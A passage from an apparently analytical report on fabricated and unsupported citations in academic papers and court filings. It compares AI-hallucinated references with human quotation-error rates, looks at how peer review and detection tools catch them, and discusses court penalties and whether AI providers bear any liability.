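| Fabricated references at SIGCSE TS, a computing education conference | 3 (2025) | 17 (2026) |

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) gives a much larger estimate of 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone, based on an audit of 111 million references in papers from three preprint servers and a biomedical archive. The studies cover different papers, but their different methods probably also explain part of the gap. The *Lancet* study could verify only references with a standard identifier, such as a DOI, and an invented reference may not have one.

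Peer review missed many of these errors. GPTZero, which sells AI detection, scanned 4,841 papers that the AI conference NeurIPS accepted in 2025. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that the scan found 100 fabricated citations in 53 of the papers, about 1 percent, although three to five reviewers had read each one. Yin likewise reports that journals and preprint server moderators catch only a fraction of invented references. Organisers could run the same kind of scan on submitted papers, while they can still reject them.

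Fabricated citations are hard to spot by eye. *HalluCitation Matters* notes that most affected papers contain only a few. In one example from *Testing Our Foundations*, the title and venue belonged to a real paper, but every author was wrong. The names listed were all prominent researchers in the field, so a reviewer might well have found the reference reassuring.

Citation-checking software makes mistakes too. The computing education study started with 464 suspicious references and, using a cautious standard, confirmed only 30 as fabricated. Software can also miss papers that contain fabricated references. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-examined 50 survey papers about AI and found 13 fabricated references, all in four papers. The first version of the audit had failed to extract any citations from 16 of the 50, including three of those four.

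### How often human authors misrepresent their sources

Long before chatbots existed, authors were citing real papers for claims that those papers do not contain. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* opens with a warning from Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that reference numbers "may be no more than the trappings of credibility".

Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, define a *quotation error* as a reference that does not support the authors' claim. Medical researchers use the term even when the author paraphrases. It is the human counterpart of an unsupported citation in an AI answer. The review found 46 studies of the problem, covering 32,000 quotations or references. Their earlier review, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge,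 2015), combined 28 studies and estimated that 25.4 percent of quotations contained an error and 11.9 percent a major one. The total error rate varied widely between studies, and the lowest was 6.7 percent.

The medical figure of 25.4 percent is close to the one in four citations that the 2023 audit of AI search systems found unsupported. However, the medical figure includes minor errors, and the two kinds of study set different standards for support. The comparison is a reason not to treat published papers as a perfect standard, but it does not show that AI systems cite as well as people do.

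Unsupported citations appear to be far more common in papers than fabricated ones. The papers in the *Lancet* study had about 50 references each, so 277 papers would contain roughly 13,850. If 11.9 percent of those had a major quotation error, there would be about 1,650 errors, compared with one or two fabricated references. The estimate is rough because the error rate comes from older papers and counts quotations, not references. But even if the study missed nine out of ten fabricated references, major quotation errors would still outnumber them by about a hundred to one.

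### Whether penalties have reduced the problem

At first, penalties did not stop the increase in court cases involving false citations. The database contained 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90 percent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). US entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and Vaquill counted another 361 in 2026 by mid-October.

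But these numbers could have risen without lawyers becoming more careless. In a survey cited by Hicks, 96 percent of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80 percent a year earlier. Judges and opposing lawyers also had better tools and more reason to suspect a citation. More use and better detection could raise the count even if the share of AI-assisted briefs with false citations were falling.

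The count has started to fall. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools, which would mean penalties played a smaller role.

Part of the decline may also come from a delay in finding decisions. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from earlier years. The database listed only 712 at the end of 2025, so roughly 230 older decisions must have been added since, an increase of about a third. If the figure for the third quarter of 2026 grew by the same proportion, it would reach about 500 and exceed the current figure for the first quarter. Charlotin may find decisions faster now, so the decline could still be real.

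Better models could also misdescribe real cases instead of inventing fake ones, and courts are less likely to notice that error. The number of undetected incidents is unknown, as Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) points out, although the known incidents are very few compared with all litigation.

Fines alone may be too small to deter much. Suppose a lawyer would need five hours, worth $300 each, to read every cited case. A $3,000 fine outweighs the $1,500 saved only if the chance of being caught is above one half. Other penalties can be much heavier, including a lost case or, in a June 2026 decision that Vaquill describes, a six-month suspension from practising before the court. Courts also apply penalties unevenly. According to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*, one appeals court merely reminded a lawyer to take care, despite what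 a dissenting judge called "an astonishing number" of erroneous and invented citations.

### Why the penalty seldom reaches the provider

In all these cases, the court punished the person who filed the document. The company that built the AI system paid nothing, so the penalty could affect it only through its customers.

Even this indirect pressure is weak when nobody knows which product caused the error. By Vaquill's count, only 117 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers named a tool. About half of those mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers. Such products can search legal databases, but a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found that they hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 percent.

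Legal technology companies have at least changed their marketing. *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (beSpacific, 2026) reports that Charlotin compared their past and present claims about hallucinations and found that most had overclaimed and later backtracked. A company that wants to protect its reputation can also add an automatic lookup for every cited case. That would remove most fabricated citations at little cost, but it would leave citations to real cases that don't support the claim. This fits the earlier prediction that pressure from readers reduces fabrication first.

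Legal liability would put more direct pressure on providers. In the market experiments, it improved sellers' behaviour far more than verifiability did. Willison (2026) quotes an argument, tagged with the name of the security expert Bruce Schneier, that the law should treat an AI agent as an agent of whoever deploys it. A search company would then be liable for errors in its AI summaries, as if it had hired people to write them. But when a law firm uses a chatbot to draft a brief, the firm is arguably the deployer, so the penalty would still fall on the firm.
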